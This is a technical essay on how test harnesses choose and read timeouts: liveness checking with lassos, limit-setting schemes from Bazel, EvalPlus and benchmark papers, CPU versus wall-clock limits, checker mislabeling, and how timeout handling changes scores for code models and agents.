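A repeated state can prove that a system can run forever without the awaited event happening, so the tester doesn't have to guess. In *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002) look for a run of a finite system that returns to an earlier state before the event has happened. Such a run is called a lasso because it has a stem that leads from the initial state into a loop that can repeat forever.

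The paper's first example is a counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, with the requirement that it eventually reach −1. The counter has five possible states, including −1, so a deadline-based check can wait five steps and then report a failure. The paper's method saves one state, compares each later state with it, and records whether the awaited event has occurred. If the saved state is the initial 0, the counter returns to it after four steps without having reached −1, which proves that it never will. The one-step difference is trivial here, but a real program has far too many states to wait out, and its loop may be only a few steps long.

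For the repaired division server, a state consists of the position of each thread in the code, the owner of each lock and the pending requests. After six steps of the livelock, all of these are back where they started and nobody has an answer. But B retrying alone while the scheduler ignores A also returns to an earlier state, after only three steps. To exclude such loops, Mudduluru and colleagues accept a lasso as a violation only if it is hot throughout and fair:

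Every process that could run at some point in the loop does run at some point in the loop.

The lockstep loop passes this test because both threads run, while the loop in which only B runs fails it because A could run but never does. A fair lasso proves that the program can wait forever under a fair schedule, but not that such a schedule is likely.

The proof also requires the complete state, which for a real distributed program includes every variable, every message in transit and perhaps the contents of the disk. Mudduluru and colleagues therefore record only part of the state: what each process is broadly doing and which types of message are waiting for it. Two different states can then look the same, so when their tool finds an apparent loop, it makes the program repeat the same scheduling choices ten times. It reports a bug only if the program stays hot and the same processes can run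 at each step.

This replay is still a deadline, though one based on much more information. It would wrongly reject a program that takes a different route after 20 failed attempts if the recorded state left out the count of attempts. In the experiments, Mudduluru and colleagues found no false reports among the runs they inspected by hand, and in the others every loop that repeated ten times also repeated 10,000 times. In a leader-election program with no known bug, the tool discarded 60,921 apparent loops and reported none. On Azure Storage vNext it flagged 0.02 percent of runs, compared with 89 percent for the threshold method. It also found the livelock between two processes in 17.3 percent of runs, because the loop has to occur by chance only once before the tool replays it. With five processes the rate fell to 0.03 percent. The tool's average running time was about twice that of the threshold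 method.

A program whose state keeps growing may never return to an earlier state. The division server, for example, adds every request to its log, so the log is longer after each one. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues note that searching for lassos is not enough for systems with infinitely many states, because some such systems violate a liveness property without ever entering a loop. A finite program can also take too long to reach its loop. In one version of PoolServer, another production system at Microsoft, Mudduluru and colleagues found no bugs in 10,000 runs of at most 500 steps. The developers said they used a limit of 5,000, and with that limit the search found a bug in 0.03 percent of runs.

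## How the length of the deadline is chosen

The bare harness for `divide` stops waiting after ten seconds, a limit that isn't based on anything about division. A shorter limit would stop more correct programs before they finish, while a longer one would let hanging programs tie up the machine for more time. If a harness runs 1,000 programs one after another and 50 of them hang, it spends a little over eight minutes waiting for those 50 with a ten-second limit, and more than eight hours with a ten-minute limit. The methods for choosing a limit differ mainly in how much the harness author must know about the task beforehand.

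### One limit for every task

The simplest method is to give every program the same time limit. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026), a study of how models repair failed programs, started with five seconds per test. Task 39 of HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, asks for the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. One correct solution took about 5.1 seconds on Jha's computer, so it passed or failed depending on how busy the machine was. A correct program that timed out could therefore end up among the failed programs the study collected for repair.

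Jha calls the flat limit "indefensible in both directions" but gives an example only of a limit that is too short. For an example of one that is too long, suppose a known solution to some task returns in 0.05 seconds. A five-second limit would pass a program nearly 100 times slower, and the harness would wait five seconds for each hang when one second would have been more than enough.

A time limit also doesn't restrict memory use. One program in Jha's study grew to 92 GB, and losing its worker process deadlocked the pool scoring the other programs. Jha then gave each scoring job its own process and memory limit.

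One way to check a constant is to score the same programs under several limits. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems:

| Limit per test | Share of solutions that pass |
|---|---|
| 10 s | 44.2% |
| 5 s | 43.6% |
| 2 s | 42.0% |
| 1 s | 40.1% |
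| 0.5 s | 37.2% |
| 0.1 s | 30.6% |

Cutting the limit from ten seconds to five lowered the score by 0.6 points, while cutting it from one second to a tenth of a second lowered it by 9.5. Chambon and colleagues report the same score, 44.2 percent, with a ten-second limit and with no limit, so ten seconds was long enough for this model on these tests. A strict limit also made models harder to compare. Across eight differently trained versions of the model, the gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 3.6 points at ten seconds to 1.0 point at a tenth of a second.

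### Declared size classes

Bazel, a tool that builds software and runs its tests, lets the author of a test choose among four limits. Bazel's *Test encyclopedia* also recommends a minimum running time for each class, so that quick tests do not get long limits:

| Class | Limit | Recommended minimum running time |
|---|---|---|
| short | 60 s | 0 s |
| moderate | 300 s | 30 s |
| long | 900 s | 300 s |
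| eternal | 3,600 s | 900 s |

An author can instead declare a test's size as small, medium, large or enormous, and Bazel derives the timeout class from that. If the author declares nothing, Bazel assumes a medium test and allows 300 seconds. A "moderate" test that finishes in 5.5 seconds should be changed to "short", according to the encyclopedia.

The classes are coarse, so the safety margin depends on where a test falls within its class. A moderate test that takes 30 seconds can become ten times slower before it times out, while one that takes 280 seconds will time out if the machine slows by a little over 7 percent. Bazel advises authors to set the limit as tight as they can without causing flakiness (verdicts that change between runs of the same code). Following this advice would put the 280-second test in the long class, but the test is shorter than the recommended minimum of 300 seconds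 for that class.

Size classes suit programmers who test their own code, because they have usually seen the test run before they choose a class. Someone writing a harness for generated code knows the test but has not seen the programs it will check, and a new program may need far more time than the last one. A known solution to the same task can at least show how much work the task requires.

### A multiple of a reference solution's time

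EvalPlus is a project that adds many more tests to HumanEval and to MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Each task comes with a reference solution that is known to be correct. EvalPlus measures how long the reference takes and, by default, allows four times as long, with a minimum of one second. The rule in EvalPlus' *Program Execution* is:

T = max(1 s, 4 × reference time)

The deadline T is four times the reference's running time, with a minimum of 1 second. The minimum applies when the reference takes less than 0.25 seconds. If the reference takes 0.05 seconds, for example, four times that is only 0.2 seconds, so T is 1 second. If the reference takes 1.5 seconds, T is 6 seconds.

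| Reference time | 4 × reference time | T | How much slower a program may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.2 s | 1 s | 20 times |
| 0.25 s | 1 s | 1 s | 4 times |
| 1.5 s | 6 s | 6 s | 4 times |

The factor of four has to allow for both a slower program and a slower machine. Above the one-second minimum, a program passes only if its slowdown relative to the reference, multiplied by the machine's slowdown since EvalPlus timed the reference, is at most 4. With a 1.5-second reference, the limit is 6 seconds, and a program that is half as fast takes 3 seconds if the machine's speed hasn't changed. If the machine slows by a factor of 1.8, the program takes 5.4 seconds and still passes, but at a factor of 2.5 it takes 7.5 seconds and fails. EvalPlus suggests that users whose machines are slow and whose results vary a lot raise both the factor and the minimum.

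The minimum matters because small delays can exceed short running times. If a reference takes 2 milliseconds, a deadline of four times that is 8 milliseconds, and an ordinary delay in starting or scheduling the process can be longer. Chambon and colleagues found that correct human solutions to one collection of contest problems took 88 milliseconds per test on average, which is within the 10 to 100 millisecond range of the disturbances they were concerned about. In their simulations of such short tests, with noise of around 100 milliseconds, comparing two programs by whether they timed out identified the faster one only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

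A fixed factor allows for programs that are uniformly slower, but not for ones whose running time grows faster with the size of the input. Suppose the reference needs n steps for an input of size n, a generated program needs n², and the computer runs ten million steps a second. For n = 1,000, the program takes 0.1 seconds and passes, although it is 1,000 times slower than the reference. For n = 10,000, it takes 10 seconds and fails, because the reference takes only a thousandth of a second and the deadline T is still 1 second. Whether the program passes therefore depends on the largest input in the tests.

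T also depends on how the reference is written. With Python's built-in `divmod` as the reference for `divide`, T would be one second, enough for about ten million subtractions. `divide(110_000_000, 1)` needs 11 seconds, so it would fail. A reference that used repeated subtraction would also take 11 seconds, so T would be 44 seconds and the same call would pass. Both references return correct answers, but only the second follows the original request to avoid the built-in division operators. A reference written under the same restrictions as the generated code gives a fairer limit, though it can also let a slow method pass.

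For HumanEval and MBPP, Jha switched to EvalPlus's rule. The 5.1-second solution to task 39 would pass under that rule if the reference solution took at least 1.275 seconds on the same input. Jha kept the five-second limit for LiveCodeBench, which has no reference timings.

### Profiling each problem

Checking times for some tasks vary so much that even a large fixed limit is too short for some proofs and wasteful for others. In *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models write machine-checkable proofs about cryptographic routines in assembly language. Each proof is a program that the proof assistant HOL Light executes. The benchmark has 2,284 problems, and checking a human-written proof can take from milliseconds to hours.

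If every problem had a three-hour limit and every submission hung, scoring one model would take 6,852 hours of machine time, or more than nine months on a single worker. A two-minute limit would reduce that to 76 hours but reject the longest human proofs. Rao and colleagues therefore measured how long the human proofs take and set a limit for each problem.

Rao and colleagues first raised the existing limits so that none would interrupt a proof. They then ran all the human proofs three times through the same harness that scores the models, and every proof finished each time. The times varied between runs, with large differences for some of the heaviest proofs. They attribute this to the operating system's scheduling, memory pressure, automatic memory clean-up and proofs running in parallel. For each problem, they took the longest time and a high percentile from the three runs and multiplied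 these by a safety margin, which was larger for heavy proofs than for light ones. All limits are between 120 and 10,800 seconds (three hours).

Suppose the deadline is twice the longest run, with a minimum of 120 seconds and a maximum of three hours. A proof that took 40, 45 and 60 minutes would get two hours. A proof that took half a second would get the minimum of 120 seconds, because twice its run is only one second. A proof that took two hours would get three hours instead of four, which reduces its margin to 1.5.

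Profiling shows that at least one valid proof fits within each limit, but not how long other valid proofs take. The benchmark accepts any correct proof, so a model might find one that is much slower than the human proof, and the safety margin would have to cover the difference.

Stored times can also become outdated when the machines change. Chambon and colleagues compared stored running times with fresh ones on their own testing service and found a rank correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would mean an identical order. After they used a scaling factor and a constant to correct for changes in the service's speed, the correlation rose to 0.96. A harness that relies on old profiles could periodically rerun a sample of the reference solutions and adjust its limits in the same way.

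### Fitting the tests to the limit

An author can also keep the limit and remove the tests that correct programs cannot finish in time. This is useful when a model has generated the tests, because some may contain inputs that are too large.

Chambon and colleagues asked a model to write programs that generate test inputs for contest problems, and used agreement among human solutions to determine the expected outputs. They then ran the generated tests on human solutions that had passed the original tests. A correctness test became a candidate for removal if more than 20 percent of these solutions timed out on it. The threshold was 90 percent for tests meant to measure speed, because a test that is too slow for some correct programs helps distinguish fast programs from slow ones.

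The timeout filter can remove at most 25 percent of a problem's generated tests, and it never removes an original test. Suppose a problem has 100 generated correctness tests and 50 correct human solutions. A test exceeds the threshold if at least 11 solutions time out on it. If 40 tests exceed it, the filter removes the worst 25 and keeps the other 15. Any human solution that fails the remaining tests is then dropped from the pool of correct solutions. If more than a quarter of that pool is lost, Chambon and colleagues discard the whole problem without deciding whether the tests or the solutions are wrong.

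The filter depends on most of the human solutions being reasonably fast. If most of them share a slow method, many will time out on a valid large test, and the filter may discard that test even though it would have exposed the same slowness in generated code. A separate group of speed tests with a looser threshold reduces this risk.

### What the clock measures

A program can do very different amounts of work in ten seconds of wall-clock time, because that time includes periods when the program is waiting for the processor. CPU time excludes these periods. If two processes share one core equally, `divide(110_000_000, 1)` still uses about 11 seconds of CPU time but takes about 22 seconds of wall-clock time.

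CPU time is therefore less sensitive to other work on the machine, but a CPU limit alone would never stop a sleeping program such as the deadlocked division server. It can also stop a fast program, since one that keeps four cores busy for three seconds uses 12 seconds of CPU time and would exceed a ten-second limit. A harness on Linux or macOS can combine a strict CPU limit with a looser wall-clock limit:

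```python
import resource, subprocess, sys

def limit_cpu():
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CPU, (10, 10))

subprocess.run([sys.executable, "test_divide.py"],
               preexec_fn=limit_cpu, timeout=60)
```

The CPU limit stops a busy loop after ten seconds of CPU time, and the wall-clock limit stops a sleeping process after a minute. The operating system counts CPU time separately for each process, so a program that starts other processes gets a new ten-second allowance for each of them. Bazel limits elapsed time instead of CPU time. It guarantees each test at least one processor core but does not guarantee the core's speed.

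Running many tests in parallel makes wall-clock limits less reliable. EvalPlus warns against using 64 workers on a four-core machine. If the workers share the cores equally, each gets a sixteenth of a core, and a program that needs 0.1 seconds of CPU time takes 1.6 seconds. It would fail under the one-second minimum time limit, although it would finish well within that limit on an idle machine.

Chambon and colleagues measured a similar effect on the computers that were also training their model. When they reran unchanged code there, its speed ranking against a fixed set of human solutions changed by 41.2 percentage points on average. They moved the tests to a separate cluster that isolates each run.

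A CPU limit cannot fix problems with other shared resources. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes parallel evaluations that failed because they exceeded the download limits of outside package registries. One test deadlocked in the sandbox because some of its threads never got processor time, and a longer deadline would not have helped. Replacing a `pass` statement in the test with `time.sleep(0)`, which lets another thread run, fixed the deadlock.

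The first run of a program, called a cold start, is often slower than later ones because the computer has to load the interpreter and libraries from disk. Suppose a function needs 0.3 seconds, and loading its library takes 0.9 seconds the first time and 0.2 seconds afterwards. With a one-second limit on the whole process, the first run takes 1.2 seconds and fails, while later runs take 0.5 seconds and pass. The harness can do an untimed warm-up run, or start the clock after loading. Rao and colleagues similarly exclude compilation and time only the proof. A harness that starts the clock late still needs an outer limit, because generated code can hang while it loads.

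A limit can apply to each test or to a whole suite. EvalPlus limits each test, whereas Bazel limits the whole test target, which may contain many tests. In a suite of 100 tests, a program that takes 0.7 seconds on every test meets a limit of one second per test but exceeds a limit of 60 seconds for the suite, because it needs 70 seconds in total. If a program instead takes 50 seconds on one test and almost no time on the others, it exceeds only the per-test limit. Per-test limits make it easier to find the input that caused a hang, but the total time can be long. A program that hangs on each of 700 tests would take nearly 12 minutes with a one-second limit, unless the harness stops at the first failure, as EvalPlus does by default.

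### Time and hardware in agent benchmarks

Coding agents are models that run commands, edit files and respond to the results over many steps. Terminal-Bench tests them on command-line tasks inside containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and resource limits. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) reports that in version 2.0, each task has one time limit for the agent's work and another for the tests that follow. The agent's limit has to cover the time the model spends thinking as well as the time its code takes to run, so a slow connection to the model can cause a timeout even when every command is fast.

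Task contributors to version 2.0 set these limits from their own use of time, memory and processors, and some limits were too tight. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of version 2.0's 89 tasks to produce version 2.1. Where a resource limit was too tight, they generally allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. For one password-cracking task, they changed only the time and memory limits, and the pass rate rose from 75.0 to 86.7 percent.

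A reference solution that needs 20 minutes would get at least 30 under this rule. That ensures the reference can finish, but it is a weak guide to how long an agent needs, because an agent has to find the solution first. Even after the repairs, more than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18 percent with Google's agent software to 68 percent with Anthropic's, though different models ran on each. These figures exclude the roughly 27 percent of all attempts that ended in infrastructure errors.

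Buchanan and colleagues then extended the time limits by a factor of up to 32. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex software than with the benchmark's own, Terminus-2. The longer limits closed that gap, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini they reduced a 30-point gap to 5. Most of Codex's apparent advantage was therefore speed. Some tasks remained unsolved under the longer limits, even though few attempts still timed out.

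Hardware limits can change scores even when the deadline stays the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's processor and memory allowance to no cap. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 0.5 percent of tasks.

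Anthropic found that raising the limits to about three times the specified resources reduced crashes but made no clear change to the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, extra resources let the model use methods that had not been possible before. In one statistics task, some models began by installing several large Python libraries, and under strict limits they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics with Python's standard library and needed much less memory. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task its specified resources and stopping it only at a higher ceiling, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

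The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, averaged over ten attempts at each of 227 problems. A comparison of two single runs could easily miss a difference that small. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. They found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

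Developers also use different deadlines when reporting scores on the same benchmark. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes multiplying each task's limit by 12, with a cap of 12 hours. In *Motif 3*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2026) used two hours or the task's own limit, whichever was longer.

| Task's own limit | 12 times the limit, at most 12 hours | At least 2 hours |
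|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| 3 hours | 12 hours | 3 hours |

An agent therefore gets six times as long for a one-hour task in one evaluation as in the other. Longer limits changed GPT-5.4's results so much that a difference of a few points between two such scores is not good evidence that one model is more capable.

When a task times out whatever the agent does, the test setup may be the cause. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the tests for the same five Terminal-Bench 1.1 tasks timed out with both kinds of agent and at every level of effort. Those tasks stayed in the totals, so they lowered the scores without helping to distinguish the agents.

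Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets the same time limit for the agent's work on every task. To choose it, the maintainers ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then looked for a setting that did not affect the scores. They settled on eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reached, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Changing an agent's time or hardware limits now requires a new major version of the benchmark, after which earlier results do not count until someone reruns them.

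## What a timeout does and does not show

Even with a carefully chosen deadline, a timeout shows only that a program needs more time than the deadline allows, and the program may never finish. Statisticians call such a cut-off running time censored. Suppose the deadline is 10 seconds, three programs finish in 2, 4 and 7 seconds, and two others time out. Averaging only the finished runs gives 4.3 seconds but leaves out the slowest programs. Counting the other two as 10 seconds each gives 6.6 seconds, which is only a lower limit on the true average. The median is 7 seconds however long the other two would have taken.

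If the requirement includes the ten-second deadline, a program that times out has failed. If the program only has to finish eventually, the run is inconclusive, a result that Bollig's monitor can report with a question mark.

### What can lie behind a timeout

A program that times out may be hanging, like `divide(7, 0)`, or it may be correct but slow, like `divide(110_000_000, 1)`, which needs 11 seconds. A timeout can also hide a wrong answer. With the faulty condition `y < r`, the second call would return a quotient of 109,999,999 and a remainder of 1, but the harness stops it before it returns.

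A program that is running out of memory can also be reported as a timeout. A version of `divide` that saved every remainder in a list would use roughly 40 bytes per round, or 4 GB after ten seconds. If the machine allowed each process 4.2 GB, the program would not crash until half a second after the deadline, so the harness would report a timeout.

Some programs that time out are only waiting. A call to `input()` waits forever if nobody types anything, and the two deadlocked threads of the division server also wait forever. Other programs have finished their work but not exited, for example because a background thread is still running. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents*, models coordinated several agents in simple games with a limit of 900 seconds. Eight of GPT-5.4's 24 trials reached the limit, and one of them had already completed a valid relay of messages.

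LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, notes that a timeout can also occur after the function has returned, if the returned value is malformed. Its example is a linked list (a chain of items that each point to the next) that loops back on itself. A judge that follows the list to compare it with the expected answer never reaches the end.

The harness can also cause a timeout, and many harnesses give it the same label as a timeout caused by the submitted code. LeetCode distinguishes the two, using "Time Limit Exceeded" for problems with the submitted code and "Timeout" for a busy server queue, in which case the user should submit again.

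Chambon and colleagues describe a local sandbox in which a parent process waits for replies from the process that runs the code. The timing of a timeout report therefore depends partly on how promptly the machine lets the parent check. When they compared this sandbox with their separate testing service, pass rates were close with a ten-second limit. With a limit of a tenth of a second, the local sandbox passed many more programs because it measured shorter running times for the same code.

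Recording processor time as well as elapsed time narrows down the cause. For a program with one thread and a ten-second deadline, the typical pattern is:

| Cause | Processor time used | Result of a much longer run |
|---|---|---|
| endless busy loop | about 10 s | another timeout |
| slow, correct code | about 10 s | a pass |
| slow, wrong code | about 10 s | a wrong answer |
| growing memory use | up to 10 s | a crash |
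| waiting for input or a lock | almost none | another timeout |
| overloaded machine | well under 10 s | often a pass |

The first three rows look identical at the deadline, though a longer run can separate the second from the third.

### The checker derived from HumanEval

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, publishes a checker adapted from the one OpenAI released with HumanEval. It runs the generated code and its tests as one program in a child process. In outline, with different names and without the clean-up code, it works like this:

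```python
def run_child(program, results, limit):
    try:
        with alarm(limit):              # inner timer
            exec(program, {})
        results.append("passed")
    except AlarmWentOff:
        results.append("timed out")
    except BaseException as error:
        results.append(f"failed: {error}")

def check(program, limit):
    results = Manager().list()          # shared by both processes
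    child = Process(target=run_child,
                    args=(program, results, limit))
    child.start()
    child.join(timeout=limit + 1)       # outer limit
    if child.is_alive():
        child.kill()
    if not results:
        results.append("timed out")
    return results[0] == "passed"
```

`check` creates a shared list, starts the child and waits for it to end. The child runs the program with `exec`. The line that appends "passed" comes after `exec`, so the child reaches it only if the whole program, including the tests, runs without an uncaught exception. If the inner timer goes off first, it raises an exception in whatever code is running, and the child records "timed out". Any other exception counts as a failure.

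The outer limit is needed because the inner timer does not always work. Python handles the timer's signal only between its own instructions. A call such as `sum(range(10**12))` spends hours inside a single compiled function, so Python would not raise the exception until the function returned. `check` therefore stops waiting one second after the inner limit and kills the child. If the list is still empty, `check` adds "timed out".

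With a limit of ten seconds, six runs would end as follows:

| Run | What ends it | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| `divide(17, 5)` returns the right answer | the program ends normally | passed |
| an assertion fails | the assertion's exception | failed |
| `divide(7, 0)` loops forever | the inner timer, at 10 s | timed out |
| `divide(7, 0)`, retried after every exception | the outer limit, at about 11 s | timed out |
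| `divide(7, 0)`, in a test that expects an exception | the inner timer, at 10 s | passed |
| the operating system kills the child after 2 s | the child's death | timed out |

In the fourth run, the generated code wraps the division in a loop that catches exceptions and retries. The timer raises an ordinary Python exception, so the loop catches it and calls `divide(7, 0)` a second time. The timer goes off only once, so the program continues until the outer limit stops it.

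The fifth run is a false pass. A reasonable test for a zero divisor checks that the function raises an error:

```python
try:
    divide(7, 0)
except Exception:
    pass            # an error is the correct response
else:
    assert False
```

The original `divide` raises no error and loops forever. After ten seconds the timer raises its exception inside the loop, the test accepts this as the expected error, and the program ends normally. The child then records "passed" for a function that hangs on the input under test. Deriving the timer's exception from `BaseException` instead of `Exception` would fix this test, though a bare `except:` would still catch the exception. Killing the process from outside avoids the problem because the code has no exception to catch.

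In the last run, the child dies without writing to the list. This can happen if the machine runs out of memory or compiled code crashes. `join` returns as soon as the child is dead, and `check` labels the empty list "timed out" after only two seconds. The process cannot pass by vanishing, as it might with a harness that trusts the exit status, but the label is wrong. Anyone who responded by raising the time limit would get the same result again. The parent has enough information to tell the cases apart:

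```python
if child.is_alive():
    child.kill()
    label = "timed out"
elif not results:
    label = f"died, exit code {child.exitcode}"
```

The checker has a similar problem with memory. It can set a memory limit, but the published code calls the relevant function without a value, so no limit applies. If a limit were set, a Python program that asked for too much memory would usually raise an exception, and the checker would label it "failed". As published, the operating system may kill the process instead, and the checker then labels the program "timed out".

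Hugging Face's version rules out waiting for keyboard input as the cause of a timeout. It replaces the input stream with one that raises an error whenever the program tries to read from it, so a call to `input()` fails at once.

The outer limit also starts at a different time from the inner one. It starts once the parent has launched the child, while the inner limit starts just before `exec`. Suppose the machine is so busy that the child takes 1.2 seconds to get ready, and the program then needs 9.9 seconds to run. The program would finish within the inner limit of 10 seconds, but the parent kills it at 11 seconds, 0.1 seconds before it would finish.

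### Running timed-out programs for longer

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, measured what lay behind timeouts by giving the stopped programs 100 times as long. The programs came from models that they had trained on programming-contest problems with rewards of different strictness:

R_k = 1 if the program passes every test whose input is shorter than 10ᵏ characters, and 0 otherwise.

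They trained separate models with k from 2 to 6, and another with all the tests. Any program that earns a stricter reward also earns the looser ones. With k = 2, a slow program that needs n² steps for an input of length n can earn the full reward, because the large inputs that would expose it do not count.

Zheng and colleagues then evaluated every model on LiveCodeBench with all its tests. They ordered each problem's tests by input size and stopped at the first failure. They recorded a resource-limit failure if the program exceeded a time or memory limit on that test, and a correctness failure if it crashed or gave a wrong answer within the limits.

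In runs with three random seeds, a 32-billion-parameter model had resource-limit failures on 17.3 percent of its attempts at hard problems when its training reward used only tests of up to about 1,000 characters. When the reward used all tests, that figure was 8.7 percent, but correctness failures rose from 37.5 to 49.0 percent. The share of problems solved hardly changed, because with the stricter reward the model mostly wrote incorrect programs in place of slow ones.

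More tests do not necessarily make a reward stricter. Zheng and colleagues also trained a model on an older collection with more tests but few large inputs. That model exceeded resource limits on 28.9 percent of hard problems, compared with 15.8 percent after training on the newer collection.

The rerun with 100 times the time budget covered every program with a resource-limit failure. For the models trained with all tests, the outcomes were:

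| Outcome of the longer run | Reasoning only | With a Python tool | With a full terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed every test | 34.6% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| wrong answer | 2.9% | 11.2% | 5.8% |
| out of memory | 8.7% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| timed out again | 49.0% | 41.6% | 52.2% |
| other | 4.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| programs rerun | 104 | 89 | 69 |

Across all reward levels, 16 to 40 percent of the stopped programs passed every test, and 5 to 14 percent ran out of memory. The memory failures had been invisible because the sandbox reported only the limit each program reached first.

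About half of the programs timed out again. This is not very surprising, because a hundredfold increase in time lets a program that needs n² steps for n items handle only ten times as many items. If each extra item doubles the running time, the program can handle only about six more. Some of these programs may be correct but need years to finish.

For the programs that the longer run did not resolve, Zheng and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify whether the code was logically correct but slow. They took a majority vote over several answers and reviewed disagreements by hand. Across both stages, they reclassified between 5 and 32 percent of the original resource-limit failures as correctness failures, usually mostly because of the model's classifications. In the full-terminal setting above, for example, the rerun found wrong answers in 5.8 percent of the programs,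 and the second stage raised the figure to 31.9 percent. The 16 to 40 percent that passed is firmer evidence, since those programs produced the right outputs.

These shares probably don't carry over to timeouts in general. Every program in the rerun had already passed the smaller tests for its problem, so it was more likely to be correct than a program that hung on its first test.

Extra time made much less difference in a benchmark of harder problems. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) paired NP-complete problems, which had no known fast general method at the time, with similar problems that did. For example, colouring a map so that no neighbouring regions match is NP-complete with three colours but easy with two. Raising the time limit from one second to ten increased the average score on the hard problems only from 28.5 to 31.9 percent. The score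 of the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 63.1 to 66.7 percent.

The two results are compatible. Zheng and colleagues counted only programs that had exceeded a limit, whereas Sayeedi and colleagues counted all programs, including many that had crashed or given wrong answers. The hard problems also lead models to write exhaustive searches, which may handle only three more items when given ten times as much time. Nearly half of the small gain came between five and ten seconds, so a longer limit might have added more.

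### When the other labels are wrong

A timeout rate is hard to interpret if the other labels are unreliable. The timing program that Sayeedi and colleagues used for the hard problems recorded only whether the output was correct, how long the run took and whether it timed out. A tested program that crashed produced no correct output, so it counted as a wrong answer.

They reran a random sample of 300 supposed wrong answers and recorded each process's exit status and last exception. Of these, 170 were crashes, 128 were real wrong answers and 2 were runs close to the time limit. Applying these proportions to all the failures changed the picture considerably:

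| Type of failure | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| wrong answer | 77.8% | 33.2% |
| crash | not recorded | 44.1% |
| timeout | 22.2% | 22.7% |

With 300 samples, the crash rate among programs labeled "wrong answer" has a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points, which is too small to change the conclusion. Nearly half of the crashes came from syntax or indentation errors, often because the model's answer had broken off or contained prose. Many of the programs could not start, but someone reading the original labels would have concluded that the models misunderstood the problems.

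Accurate labels also matter when a model repairs its own code. Zheng and colleagues gave a model its failed program and statistics on how the tests had ended. The prompt suggested checking the logic after a wrong answer or exception and finding a faster algorithm after a timeout. For the 32-billion-parameter model without tools, the repair rate on hard problems was 17.9 percent after training with such prompts and 14.2 percent after training with the same number of plain retries. The gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent. If a crash is labeled "timed out", as in the HumanEval-derived checker, the same prompt would suggest finding a faster algorithm that the program doesn't need.

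### Three scores from the same runs

Suppose a harness runs 100 programs, of which 60 pass, 25 fail and 15 time out. A single score has to treat the timeouts in some way:

| Treatment of the 15 timeouts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| exclude them | 60 / 85 | 70.6% |
| assume that all would have passed | 75 / 100 | 75% |

The score is exactly 60 percent if the requirement includes the deadline. If programs only have to finish eventually with the right answer, the true share is between 60 and 75 percent. Excluding the timeouts leaves this uncertainty in place, because it gives the same score as assuming that 70.6 percent of them, or between 10 and 11 programs, would have passed. If 16 to 40 percent would have passed, as in the rerun by Zheng and colleagues, the score would be between 62.4 and 66 percent.

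Excluding timeouts can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model passes 60 of 100 programs, fails 25 and times out on 15, while a second passes 62, fails 38 and never times out. The second model leads by 2 points if timeouts count as failures but trails by 8.6 if they are excluded. The models of Zheng and colleagues could produce a similar distortion. If two models each solved 30 percent of the hard problems and exceeded a limit on 17.3 and 8.7 percent of their attempts, excluding those attempts would give scores of 36.3 and 32.9 percent, making the model that writes slower programs appear better.

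Some evaluations count a timeout as an error in one measure and exclude it from another. *MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) asked models whether proposed changes to Mathlib, a library of machine-checked mathematics, were ready to be accepted. It counted answers that exceeded the time limit or had the wrong format as errors in recall, the share of each class that a model identified correctly. It left them out of AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random acceptable change above a random unacceptable one, because they contained no usable score.

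Xie and colleagues therefore also report the share of valid answers. When the models had the most information, that share was 99.9 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 56.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code's AUROC covers only slightly more than half of its cases, and those may be the easier ones.

Excluding a timeout is justified when the program under test had no influence on it. The five Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests timed out under every agent and effort level are good candidates for exclusion. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents*, Codex at high effort solved 43 of 80 tasks, or 53.8 percent, and the paper's own agent solved 40, or 50 percent. Without the five tasks, the scores would be 57.3 and 53.3 percent, so the gap between the agents would hardly change. Excluding each agent's own timeouts would remove different tasks for each agent, probably the ones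 that were hardest for it.

### Timeouts in mutation testing

Mutation testing evaluates the tests rather than the code, so it counts a hang almost as a success. A tool makes a small change to a program that already passes its tests, then reruns them. A failure means the tests detected the change, but if they all pass, they may be too weak.

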